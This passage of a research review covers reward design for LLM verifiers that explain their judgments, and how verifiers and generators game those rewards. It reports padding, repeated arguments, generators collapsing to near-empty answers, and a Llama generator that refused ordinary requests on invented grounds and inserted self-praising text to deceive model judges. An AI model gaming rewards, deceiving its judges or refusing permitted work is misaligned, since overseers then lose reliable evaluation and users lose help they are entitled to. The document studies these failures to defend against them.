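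| Verdict, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| No explanation | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |

Staging produced the best revised pages on both benchmarks, but much of its lead was already in the drafts, which the model writes before it judges anything. Revision added 2.4 and 4.7 points with staging, compared with 3.7 and 11.9 with the helpfulness reward alone. Better drafts leave less to fix, so the smaller gains don't mean that the explanations were worse. However, we can't tell from the final scores how much staging improved the explanations rather than the model's ability to write pages.

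Meng and colleagues also paired verifiers and generators saved at different points in the staged run. For any given generator, later verifiers led to better revisions. This is better evidence that the explanations became more useful during training, although it doesn't compare staging with the other rewards.

### Success despite a bad explanation

A capable generator may fix its work whatever the verifier writes. Xi and colleagues tested a reasoning model as the generator on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions. A verifier trained only with SFT gave the right verdict on 24.4% of the answers, yet the share of correct answers rose from 21.6% to 29.8% after revision. The Critique-RL verifier gave the right verdict on 51.1%, but the share of correct answers after revision was only slightly higher, at 30.4%.

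*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement in a revised draft comes from simply trying again. An 8-billion-parameter model revised the same drafts for writing tasks using different explanations, and a model judge scored the revisions.

| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
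| Written for a different draft | 0.55 |
| Written for this draft | 2.78 |

About a third of the gain therefore did not depend on the explanation. The same researchers found that larger generators improved more than smaller ones when given the same explanations, so the raw gain also depends partly on the generator.

GRPO removes some of this effect because it compares explanations of the same draft, all tested on the same generator. If the generator would have fixed the draft anyway, every explanation tends to get the same reward. But the reward still depends partly on luck. Suppose a precise explanation leads to a successful revision 90% of the time and a vague one 80%. With one revision each, the precise explanation gets the higher reward in 18% of comparisons, the vague one does in 8%, and they tie in the other 74%. Averaging over several revisions reduces this noise but takes more compute.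 *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) used five revisions per explanation and warns that five may be too few.

Good explanations can also go unrewarded, and mistaken ones can be rewarded. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the same accurate advice to add a missing piece of code led to two revisions, only one of which added it. In another, the verifier criticised a feature that already worked, and the revised page still passed. But the revision reward can detect differences that a verdict reward misses. Two explanations of a faulty petition page gave the same verdicts and earned the same verdict reward, but only one located the fault and led to a working revision.

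Bad explanations may be fairly rare among those that lead to successful repairs. Xi and colleagues collected 600 explanations that had led to a wrong answer being corrected. GPT-4o, which had the reference solutions, rated 93.3% of the explanations as high quality.

Kim and colleagues address the problem by showing a judge the draft, the explanation and the revision together. The judge scores whether the flaw the explanation describes is real, whether the generator followed the advice and whether that aspect of the work improved. Explanations from a verifier trained this way added 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for one rewarded only for better revisions. The method again requires a model to grade the explanation, as a meta-verifier does.

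### Handing over the solution

The easiest way for a verifier to help a generator may be to give it the answer. For the cable-bill problem, a verifier could write "The answer is $34" without mentioning the missing "each". The generator could copy the answer and pass the check, but a reader would learn nothing about the error.

CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions, and Tang and colleagues removed from their SFT data explanations that risked giving away the solution. Neither precaution changes the reward, so RL can still favour explanations that give the answer. Two later works use stricter rules. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a model to tutor a student, requires the tutor to make no false claims and not to give away the solution, even by leaving only trivial work. In one variant of *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the verifier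 drops any feedback that contains the reference answer unless the student's solution already contained it.

These rules are hard to apply to small errors. If a program uses "<" where it needs "≤", naming the flaw is almost the same as giving the solution.

### Work that is already correct

A correct answer has nothing to fix, so under the revision reward in *Critique-RL*, the best a verifier can do is avoid prompting a revision that makes it wrong. "This is correct" may do that as well as a careful explanation of why every step holds. Tang and colleagues give no revision reward for correct solutions, and Meng and colleagues have the verifier judge only drafts with at least one fault. None of these setups directly rewards the verifier for explaining well why correct work is correct.

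Other methods differ in how they treat feedback that doesn't improve the answer. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a verifier for sarcasm detection, treats such feedback as neutral to avoid encouraging unnecessary criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) distinguishes four outcomes, based on whether the answer was correct before and after criticism, so it can treat spoiling a correct answer differently from failing to fix a wrong one.

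Nearly correct work raises a similar problem because its score can rise only slightly. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) weights improvements by 1 / (1 − s + η), where s is the current score and η is a small constant. When η is close to zero, raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 12 times as much reward as raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. This weighting encourages the verifier to look for subtle flaws in good work.

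### Which tasks have suitable tests?

Revision rewards work best where a program can check the result. Code has unit tests, many mathematics and science questions have answer keys, and a browser can test a web page. These checks are needed only during training, so the finished verifier can judge work that has no tests or answer key.

These tests can still accept flawed work, such as a program whose bug they miss or a flawed solution that ends in the correct answer. Meng and colleagues compared their browser checks with two human reviewers on 300 interactions. The checks agreed with one reviewer 88% of the time and with the other 90%, while the reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time.

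Proofs in ordinary language, essays and advice have no comparable test, so another model has to score the revision. Xi and colleagues tried this on summaries of news articles, using a scalar reward model. The average score was 19.69 without a verifier, 19.94 with an untrained verifier and 20.81 with one trained with Critique-RL. The same reward model scored the summaries in training and in testing, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer the revised summaries.

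## How are the two rewards combined, and how does a verifier in training game them?

GRPO needs a single reward for each judgment, so a developer who scores both the verdict and the explanation has to combine the two scores. The rule for combining them determines how much reward a correct verdict with poor reasons receives, and it affects how much a verifier can gain by fooling whatever scores its explanations.

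### Five combination rules

One option is to multiply the scores, as Shao and colleagues do for DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier. Its reward is the product of the format check, the closeness of the grade to the expert's grade, and the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Suppose a proof deserves 0. A verifier that reports only real but minor flaws and grades the proof 0.5 gets 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A verifier that gives the right grade but mixes real flaws with invented ones also gets 0.5, from 1 × 1 × 0.5.

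Wang and colleagues also use a product in RationaleRM, multiplying the average precision of the verifier's reasons by 1 for a right verdict and by 0 for a wrong one. The five reasons about the advertisements, which had an average precision of 0.60, would receive a reward of 0.60 if the verifier chose Response B and 0 if it chose Response A.

In R-Align, Lai and colleagues give the verifier a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and the meta-verifier accepts its explanation, and 0 otherwise. A right verdict with a rejected explanation therefore earns the same reward as a wrong verdict.

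RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, adds a bonus to right verdicts. A wrong verdict gets 0, malformed output gets −1, and a right verdict gets

1 + w × explanation score,

where the weight w is between 0 and 1.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes adding up all the rewards and then applying GRPO as the usual approach when a model has several goals. A plain sum adds the explanation score even when the verdict is wrong. With equal weights, a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation gets the same total, 1, as a right verdict with a worthless explanation.

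DECERT avoids that tie by giving the explanation half the weight of the verdict, so every right verdict ranks above every wrong one. Sun and colleagues use these totals to choose pairs for DPO, not as GRPO rewards. Developers can also combine the rewards in stages, as Critique-RL does by rewarding verdicts first and helpfulness later.

### The same four judgments under each rule

Suppose a verifier writes four judgments of one case. Two have the right verdict, with explanation scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and two have the wrong verdict, with explanation scores of 0.7 and 0.1. The table shows their GRPO advantages. The all-or-nothing rule accepts explanations that score above 0.5, the bonus has a weight of 0.5, and the plain sum weights verdict and explanation equally. The DECERT row shows the advantages its totals would produce if they were used as GRPO rewards.

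| Rule | Right, 0.8 | Right, 0.2 | Wrong, 0.7 | Wrong, 0.1 | Sum for right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +2.0 |
| Product | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 | +1.5 |
| All or nothing | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.2 |
| Bonus | +1.22 | +0.75 | −0.99 | −0.99 | +2.0 |
| Plain sum | +1.36 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −1.36 | +1.8 |
| DECERT's total | +1.24 | +0.69 | −0.69 | −1.24 | +1.9 |

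Under the product and the all-or-nothing rule, a judgment with the right verdict but weak reasons gets a negative advantage, so training makes the whole judgment less likely, including its correct verdict. The bonus and the sums still reinforce this judgment, but less than one with the right verdict and good reasons.

The last column adds the advantages of the two right judgments, which roughly measures how strongly the group favours the right verdict. The all-or-nothing rule has the lowest total, but it separates the good explanation from the weak one most sharply, by 2.31 compared with 0.47 for the bonus. Of the four main rules, only the plain sum separates the two wrong judgments, and it discourages a well-argued wrong verdict much less than a badly argued one.

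DPO, by contrast, uses only pairs. From these four judgments, DECERT would pair the right verdict scoring 0.8 with the wrong verdict scoring 0.1 and ignore the other two. That pair differs in both verdict and explanation, so it can't teach the verifier which difference mattered. DECERT also uses pairs of explanations for the same correct verdict, which teach the verifier to prefer the better explanation.

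Strict rules also make the scorer's mistakes more harmful. Suppose the second right judgment gives a valid reason that the reference omits, and the meta-verifier rejects it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the judgment's advantage is −0.58, so training discourages it even though it is sound. RM-NLHF also rounds the explanation score to 0 or 1, but with a weight of 0.5 its rewards would be 1.5, 1, 0 and 0. The second judgment's advantage would then be +0.58, so training would still reinforce it, though less than if the reason had been accepted.

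R-Align's actual advantages differ from those in the table because Lai and colleagues trained with PPO, which compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group mean. A reward of 0 would still usually fall below the prediction, so the rule has the same general effect.

The all-or-nothing rule would also make easy cases more useful under GRPO and hard cases less useful. Suppose half of the explanations that accompany right verdicts pass. If the verifier judges an easy case correctly 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight are unanimous under a verdict-only reward, but only about 1% are under the all-or-nothing rule. For a hard case that it judges correctly 20% of the time, the share of unanimous groups rises from 17% to 43%.

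Strict rules don't seem to have harmed verdicts, since neither R-Align nor RationaleRM was noticeably less accurate than with verdict-only training. The projects used different data, scorers and starting models, so we can't tell from their results which rule is best.

### When a small weight has no effect

If every verdict in a group is right, the product, the bonus and the plain sum all give the same advantages. The product equals the explanation score, the bonus gives 1 plus a fraction of that score, and the sum gives 1 plus the whole score. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes both the 1 and the fraction, so a bonus weight of 0.01 has the same effect as a weight of 1. For example, four right verdicts with explanation scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 get advantages of +1.15, −0.82, +0.82 and −1.15 under all three rules.

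Giving the explanation score a small weight limits the damage from an unreliable scorer in groups with both right and wrong verdicts, but not in groups where all the verdicts are right. Those groups become more common as the verifier improves. In those groups, if the scorer is noisy, GRPO can turn a meaningless difference between 0.80 and 0.81 into a full-sized advantage.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a severe case of this in models trained to act over many steps. The researchers added a small reward for prediction and varied its weight over a tenfold range. The resulting advantages showed no trend with the weight, and training collapsed at every setting. The advantages reached about 7 to 9 in size because the software treated each step as a separate sample. A verifier wouldn't receive such extreme updates from one group of eight judgments, where no advantage can exceed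 2.65, but the weight can cancel in the same way.

Sun and colleagues require a minimum gap in quality between paired explanations to avoid training on tiny differences. A similar threshold could help under GRPO, but none of the verifier projects here tested one.

When every verdict in a group is wrong, the product, the all-or-nothing rule and the bonus give every judgment 0, so the verifier learns nothing from that group. The plain sum still reinforces the wrong verdict with the highest-scoring explanation, giving it an advantage of +1.15 if the explanation scores are the same four as before.

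### Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards before normalising them also hides which goal an output met. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that GRPO gives two outputs in a group the same advantage whenever their weighted totals are equal, even if their individual rewards differ. GRPO also loses information between groups, because in a group of two where one output scores 0 on both goals, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one goal or both.

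GDPO addresses this by calculating an advantage for each reward separately and then adding them up. It rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested it on models that call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. The table shows averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

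| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without the division (middle row), the model never learned the required format, though its accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO. This matters because leaving out the division seems an obvious way to stop a reward's weight from cancelling.

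Normalising the two rewards separately carries a risk for verifiers, which none of the GDPO experiments involved. For the four judgments in the first table, the combined advantages before batch rescaling would be +2.15, +0.18, −0.18 and −2.15, so the right verdict with weak reasons barely stays ahead of the wrong verdict with good ones. If the two right verdicts had explanation scores of 0.80 and 0.81, and so did the two wrong ones, the advantages would be 0, +2, −2 and 0. A wrong verdict would then tie with a right one because its explanation scored 0.01 higher. The plain sum would keep those two far apart, at about +0.99 for the right verdict and −0.99 for the wrong one.

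Setting the explanation score to 0 for wrong verdicts before normalising would solve this problem. The explanation scores would then be 0.80, 0.81, 0 and 0, and the combined advantages would be about +2 for each right verdict and −2 for each wrong one.

### Making the explanation reward depend on the verdict

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested a similar condition on mathematics, rewarding models for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost all of the length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped. In a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

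They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. This raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The share of answers that exceeded the length limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. On the four other benchmarks, GRPO's accuracy fell or stayed the same, while GDPO's rose on two.

RM-NLHF likewise makes its bonus conditional, but on a correct verdict rather than a correct answer. RM-NLHF justifies this by pointing out that wrong verdicts almost always come with bad explanations. If so, many of the explanation rewards given to wrong verdicts would come from scoring errors.

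They tested this condition by also rewarding explanations that accompanied wrong verdicts. The verifier's explanations at first matched the human comments as well as they had with the condition, but later the match stopped improving or declined. The paper calls the loss of verdict accuracy substantial, but the mean score across seven benchmarks fell only from 63.4% to 62.8%, with drops on five and slight gains on two. The result supports the condition, but most of the benefit of rewarding explanations remained without it, since a verifier with no explanation reward averaged 61.6%.

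Making the explanation reward conditional on the verdict also doesn't stop a verifier from trading accuracy for a better explanation score. Suppose a verifier is right 75% of the time and its explanations score 0.3 on average. It then finds a trick that raises the average score to 0.9, whatever the verdict. The table shows how far its accuracy could fall before its average reward dropped below the original level.

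| Rule | Original average reward | Accuracy that earns the same with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus, weight 0.5 | 0.86 | 59% |
| Product | 0.225 | 25% |
| Plain sum | 1.05 | 15% |

The bonus protects accuracy best in this example because a right verdict earns most of its reward without any explanation. The product is better if the developer trusts the scorer, since it gives a much stronger incentive to explain well.

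### Gaming that developers observed

When Wang and colleagues trained RationaleRM with the explanation reward alone, the verifier began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They call this reward hacking, though the reward didn't depend on the verdict. A verifier could list the faults that human annotators had found in Response A and then choose Response A without losing any reward. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. To prevent it, they multiplied the explanation reward by the verdict reward.

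In RM-NLHF, scoring explanations by recall, the share of the human arguments that the verifier also made, caused a different problem. The verifier learned to list far too many arguments. Its reward rose, but it did worse on benchmarks. If the human comments contain three core arguments, a list of twelve that includes all three has perfect recall. RM-NLHF switched to the F1 score, which also penalizes unmatched arguments. The same list then scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 12) = 0.4, which is too low to earn the bonus.

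Their test on 49 labelled explanations hadn't exposed this weakness. When the scoring models compared only core arguments, recall and F1 matched the labels equally often. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all arguments, recall matched 46 labels and F1 matched 42. A scorer can be accurate on existing explanations and still fail once a verifier trains against it, because the verifier starts writing explanations unlike those in the test.

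The verifier still gamed the explanation reward under F1 scoring. When the developers trained for longer with F1 and MetaRM, the model that predicts explanation rewards, the verifier began to repeat identical arguments. Its outputs became extremely long, and its explanation reward rose while its verdict reward fell. Repetition shouldn't raise an accurate F1 score, but the scoring model may have counted each copy as a new match. Suppose a verifier makes a single argument, which matches one of three human arguments. Its F1 score is 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5, just short of the bonus. If it repeats the argument so that it appears three times, and the scorer counts three matches, the score is 1. To prevent this, the developers instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

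A fixed scorer can also become less accurate during training, so RM-NLHF keeps updating MetaRM. To measure the effect, it compared MetaRM's scores during training with scores that Gemini 2.5 Pro derived from human comments. A fixed MetaRM started out about as accurate as the updated one but became steadily worse, while the updated one stayed accurate. This decline does not show that the verifier was exploiting the fixed scorer's errors.

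Similar rewards can also go wrong outside verifiers. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained models on legal questions with GRPO and rewarded them throughout for citing authentic statutes. The citation reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score on the legal task rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. The paper calls this reward hacking. For a verifier, the equivalent would be an explanation full of real quotations from the work that don't bear on the verdict.

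*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more damaging failure. Its reward favoured text that looked like a lawyer's writing, whether or not the answer was correct. As the reward rose, accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The reward encouraged longer responses, which grew to fill the length limit and left no room for the line that stated the answer. The model was not choosing the wrong answer more often. A verifier rewarded for long explanations could run out of room for its verdict in the same way. The product, the all-or-nothing rule and the bonus all discourage this because an explanation with no verdict earns nothing, or −1 in RM-NLHF.

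### Gaming that remains a concern

Some safeguards address forms of gaming that no one has reported in these verifiers. Wang and colleagues worried that one broad reason could earn credit for several human reasons. In the advertising example, "Response A ignores the instructions" might seem to cover the missing product name, the hashtags and the broken character limit. A scorer that checked each human reason separately could then give credit for three of the four. The one-to-one matching in RationaleRM and DECERT prevents this.

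Matching reasons one to one doesn't prevent a verifier from padding its list. RationaleRM limits the number of reasons when testing a verifier but not during training, and extra reasons at the end of a list can't lower average precision. The five reasons that scored 0.60 covered three of the four human points. If the verifier added ten guesses and the last one matched the fourth point, the score would rise to 0.67. The same incentive led RM-NLHF's verifier to game recall, although average precision gives much less credit for late matches. Wang and colleagues don't report padding. After training, 98.7% of their verifier's reasons cited specific evidence, so it at least didn't fill its lists with generic remarks. A limit on the number of reasons during training would remove the incentive.

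Two other loopholes follow from the reward formulas. A verifier can hedge by giving a middle grade, and a verifier rewarded only for its verdict can justify a correct grade with invented flaws.

A verifier might also learn to persuade the model that scores its explanations. Most evidence for this risk comes from judges that score answers. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and varied the accompanying explanation. Ordinary plausible explanations changed the judges' assessments about as much on average as deliberately persuasive ones. A verifier may therefore be able to raise its score just by defending its verdict fluently.

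Length can have a similar effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) padded one of two candidate answers with fluent but redundant text and tested five judge models. With the baseline method, 30–55% of the judges' explanations echoed the planted cue. PBP, the most robust method, reduced this to 15–26%.

The direction of length bias depends on the judge. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), some models, including Llama, favored answers padded with filler (bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44). Claude slightly favored shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All of them usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. A length penalty that corrects one judge's bias could therefore worsen another's.

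RL can find such weaknesses when a model trains against a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned to use authoritative language and insert comments that impersonated the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The model was solving problems rather than judging them, but a verifier rewarded by a meta-verifier is in much the same position.

Developers can test an explanation scorer for this weakness before and during training. They can make some explanations of known quality longer or more confident without changing their content, then check whether the scores rise. Repeating the test on the verifier's latest explanations matters because recall also looked sound until a verifier was trained with it as a reward.

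## What happens when another model is trained against the verifier?

A benchmark tests a verifier on a fixed set of answers, but when developers use the verifier's verdicts to train a generator, the answers change during training. RL makes any rewarded answer more likely, including a bad answer that the verifier accepts.

Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 answers includes two that are nearly empty, and the verifier accepts both. These mistakes lower its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. But if a generator trained against this verifier occasionally writes such answers, it is rewarded for them and writes them more often. Eventually almost all of its answers may be nearly empty, and the verifier will be wrong about almost all of them. Explanations don't prevent this by themselves, because the generator's reward usually comes from the verdict alone.

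### Equal accuracy, different generators

Lai and colleagues tested how well a verifier's accuracy predicts its effect on a generator. They compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which differed in accuracy by at most one point on all three benchmarks. However, RRM-32B gave mismatched explanations for its correct verdicts much more often than Qwen3-14B did.

The researchers trained two Qwen3-8B generators, one with Qwen3-14B as the verifier and the other with RRM-32B. The verifier compared each of the generator's responses with one from another model, and the generator earned 1 for a win and −1 otherwise. Responses much longer than the other model's also earned −1. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The generator trained against Qwen3-14B improved on a set of benchmarks, but the average score of the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

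Lai and colleagues then compared several verifiers. The share of a verifier's HelpSteer3 judgments with both the right verdict and the right explanation had a correlation of 0.947 with the average benchmark score of the generator trained against it, while verdict accuracy alone had a correlation of only 0.366. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks.

These figures rest on about seven verifiers: RRM-32B and six versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. RRM-32B accounts for most of the contrast. For the six Qwen3 verifiers alone, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 for judgments right in both respects and 0.81 for verdict accuracy. The collapse shows that measuring accuracy can fail to reveal a serious weakness, but seven verifiers are too few to show how often this happens. The results also don't show that RRM-32B's poor explanations reflect the weakness that its generator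 exploited.

### Generators trained with explanation-rewarded verifiers

The same experiments compared verifiers trained with R-Align, which rewards a correct verdict only if the explanation matches a reference, with verifiers trained on verdicts alone. The generator was again Qwen3-8B. Five of the eight benchmarks use answer keys, tests or rules to score mathematics, science, code and instruction following. Model judges score the other three.

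| Verifier used in training | All eight | Five scored by program | Three scored by model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.9 | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Verdict-only, 8B | 57.6 | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| R-Align, 8B | 59.7 | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| Verdict-only, 14B | 59.4 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| R-Align, 14B | 61.7 | 57.0 | 69.5 |

At 14 billion parameters, R-Align raised the average from 59.4 to 61.7, with a gain of 4.3 points on the benchmarks scored by model judges and 1.2 points on those scored by program. All four trained generators did worse than the untrained one on the program-scored benchmarks, so their overall improvement came entirely from the model judges' scores. R-Align's 1.2-point gain means that its scores on the program-scored benchmarks fell less from the untrained generator's level.

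Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with RationaleRM, which rewards a verifier for matching human reasons. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen generator and tested it on Arena-Hard v2, where a model judge compares each response with one from a baseline model. Its creative writing score was 41.12% before RL, 62.00% after training with a verdict-only verifier and 69.08% after training with RationaleRM. On hard prompts, the scores were 12.61%, 19.10% and 21.22%. The confidence intervals of the last two scores overlap, so RationaleRM's advantage over the verdict-only verifier is less certain on hard prompts than in creative writing.

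### Generators that deceived the reference judge

Liu and colleagues showed in March 2026 how misleading a model judge's scores can be. They trained three generators with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then compared the scores each received from its verifier with those from a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. The same judge had supplied the labels for training the verifiers.

With every verifier trained to grade without reasoning, the generator's rewards rose to nearly 9, the highest grade, while its scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell sharply. Larger verifiers delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Giving a 14-billion-parameter verifier a marking scheme written by gpt-oss-120b for each request didn't help either, even though the scheme raised the verifier's agreement with the reference judge.

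When generators were trained against verifiers that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read about 100 responses from a Llama generator with 8 billion parameters and found that it had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b. It refused ordinary requests on invented grounds and added text that vouched for its own response. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's judging instructions several times, but it still gave these responses high scores.

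The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard v2 tests. The Llama generator scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama generator, trained with a verifier that compares two responses, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about as high as OpenAI's o3. The other two generators did not do as well on this benchmark.

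The table shows that agreement with gpt-oss-120b didn't predict which verifiers would lead to high scores from it.

| Verifier | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Generators' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking schemes | 89.72 | Low |
| 4B, RL only | 85.10 | Low |
| 8B, RL only | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, distillation then RL | 85.94 | High |
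| 8B, distillation then RL | 89.34 | High |

The RL-only verifiers also reasoned before grading, so reasoning alone wasn't enough to produce the high scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs access to the reference judge's reasoning during training. Distillation may have made the distilled verifiers so similar to gpt-oss-120b that the same exploits worked on both, while exploits found against the other verifiers didn't transfer. In that case, the high scores reflect a weakness that the verifier and the judge share, and are poor evidence of the quality of the responses.

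This result weakens the evidence for the gains from rewarding explanations. RationaleRM's improvement in creative writing was measured on the same part of Arena-Hard v2 where the Llama generator scored 89.6% through deception. The score doesn't show whether RationaleRM's generator also cheated. A blind comparison by human readers would be better evidence.

The same doubt applies to the three R-Align benchmarks that use model judges. R-Align's verifiers learned to give reasons that Gemini 3 Pro would give and that gpt-oss-120b would accept, so they may share weaknesses with other model judges. The gain of 1.2 points on the other five benchmarks is more trustworthy, because persuasive text can't make a wrong answer match an answer key. But the gain is small, and the score on the coding benchmark fell slightly.

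### Stronger verifiers and incomplete marking schemes

Large differences in accuracy between verifiers can still matter. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. For each criterion, the verifier wrote an explanation and decided whether the answer met it.

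A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the decisions of two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% of both.

Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how often the whole panel rejected criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this rejection rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on scientific ones. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the generator trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against gpt-oss-120b kept improving.

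This doesn't contradict the results from Lai and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b differed by 9 to 16 points, far more than the two verifiers in the R-Align test, which had nearly equal accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues also measured agreement on responses from the model they were about to train, which is more informative than a benchmark of other models' responses.

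Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points the answer never stated, or accepted a related point instead of the one required. Each kind made up roughly a third of the 53,447 mistakes the researchers analysed.

A verifier can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained generator's answer on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

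A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. A long answer could therefore earn credit for many relevant points and lose little for its mistakes. The verifier's explanations might be accurate for every criterion without ever mentioning those mistakes.

### Verifiers fooled by empty answers

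Some exploits are much simpler than the deception of gpt-oss-120b. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B to compare a generator's responses with reference answers. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase with no solution, but the verifier kept accepting them.

They then tested various models on ten responses with no real content, such as punctuation marks and opening phrases. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%. The rates were lower for GPT-4o (14.6%), Claude 4 Sonnet (12.4%) and OpenAI's o1 (6.0%), but still high for responses that contain no answer. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. On 500 real responses, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed with people's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is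 agreement by chance).

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that improving a verifier's accuracy can make it easier to exploit. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to write out its reasoning before judging whether a mathematical answer matched the answer key. Fine-tuning raised precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall (the share of correct answers that were accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

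GPT-4o checked the rewards while a generator trained against this verifier. After about 450 steps, the verifier's rewards surged while the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct fell steeply. The generator had started to answer with single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. Training against the verifier from before fine-tuning led to no such collapse, although that verifier also accepted many empty answers in a separate test. Accepting empty answers was evidently not enough to cause a collapse by itself.

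### Predicting which weakness a generator exploits first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a measure called exposure. A verifier can only reward a bad pattern that the generator actually produces, so the risk depends on both models:

exposure = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the verifier accepts.

This is the number of rewards that the pattern can expect per training step. Suppose a generator writes 256 responses per step, the number used in their experiments, and sometimes produces three bad patterns:

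| Pattern | Share of responses | Share accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 60% | 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 |
| C | 4% | 10% | 256 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 1.0 |

The generator will probably exploit pattern A first because A earns the most rewards, even though the verifier accepts pattern B most readily and the generator produces pattern C most often.

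Exposure also gives a rough estimate of when exploitation will begin. In the main experiments, a pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before this happened. If it takes 400 rewards, exploitation would begin after about 130 steps for pattern A and about 350 for pattern B. These are upper estimates, because each reward makes the pattern more common, so later rewards come faster.

Lyu and colleagues tested the measure with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator, seven verifiers and 14 known patterns. On its own, the generator produced one of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that included each pattern at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of responses that showed it, were wrong and were accepted by the verifier had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

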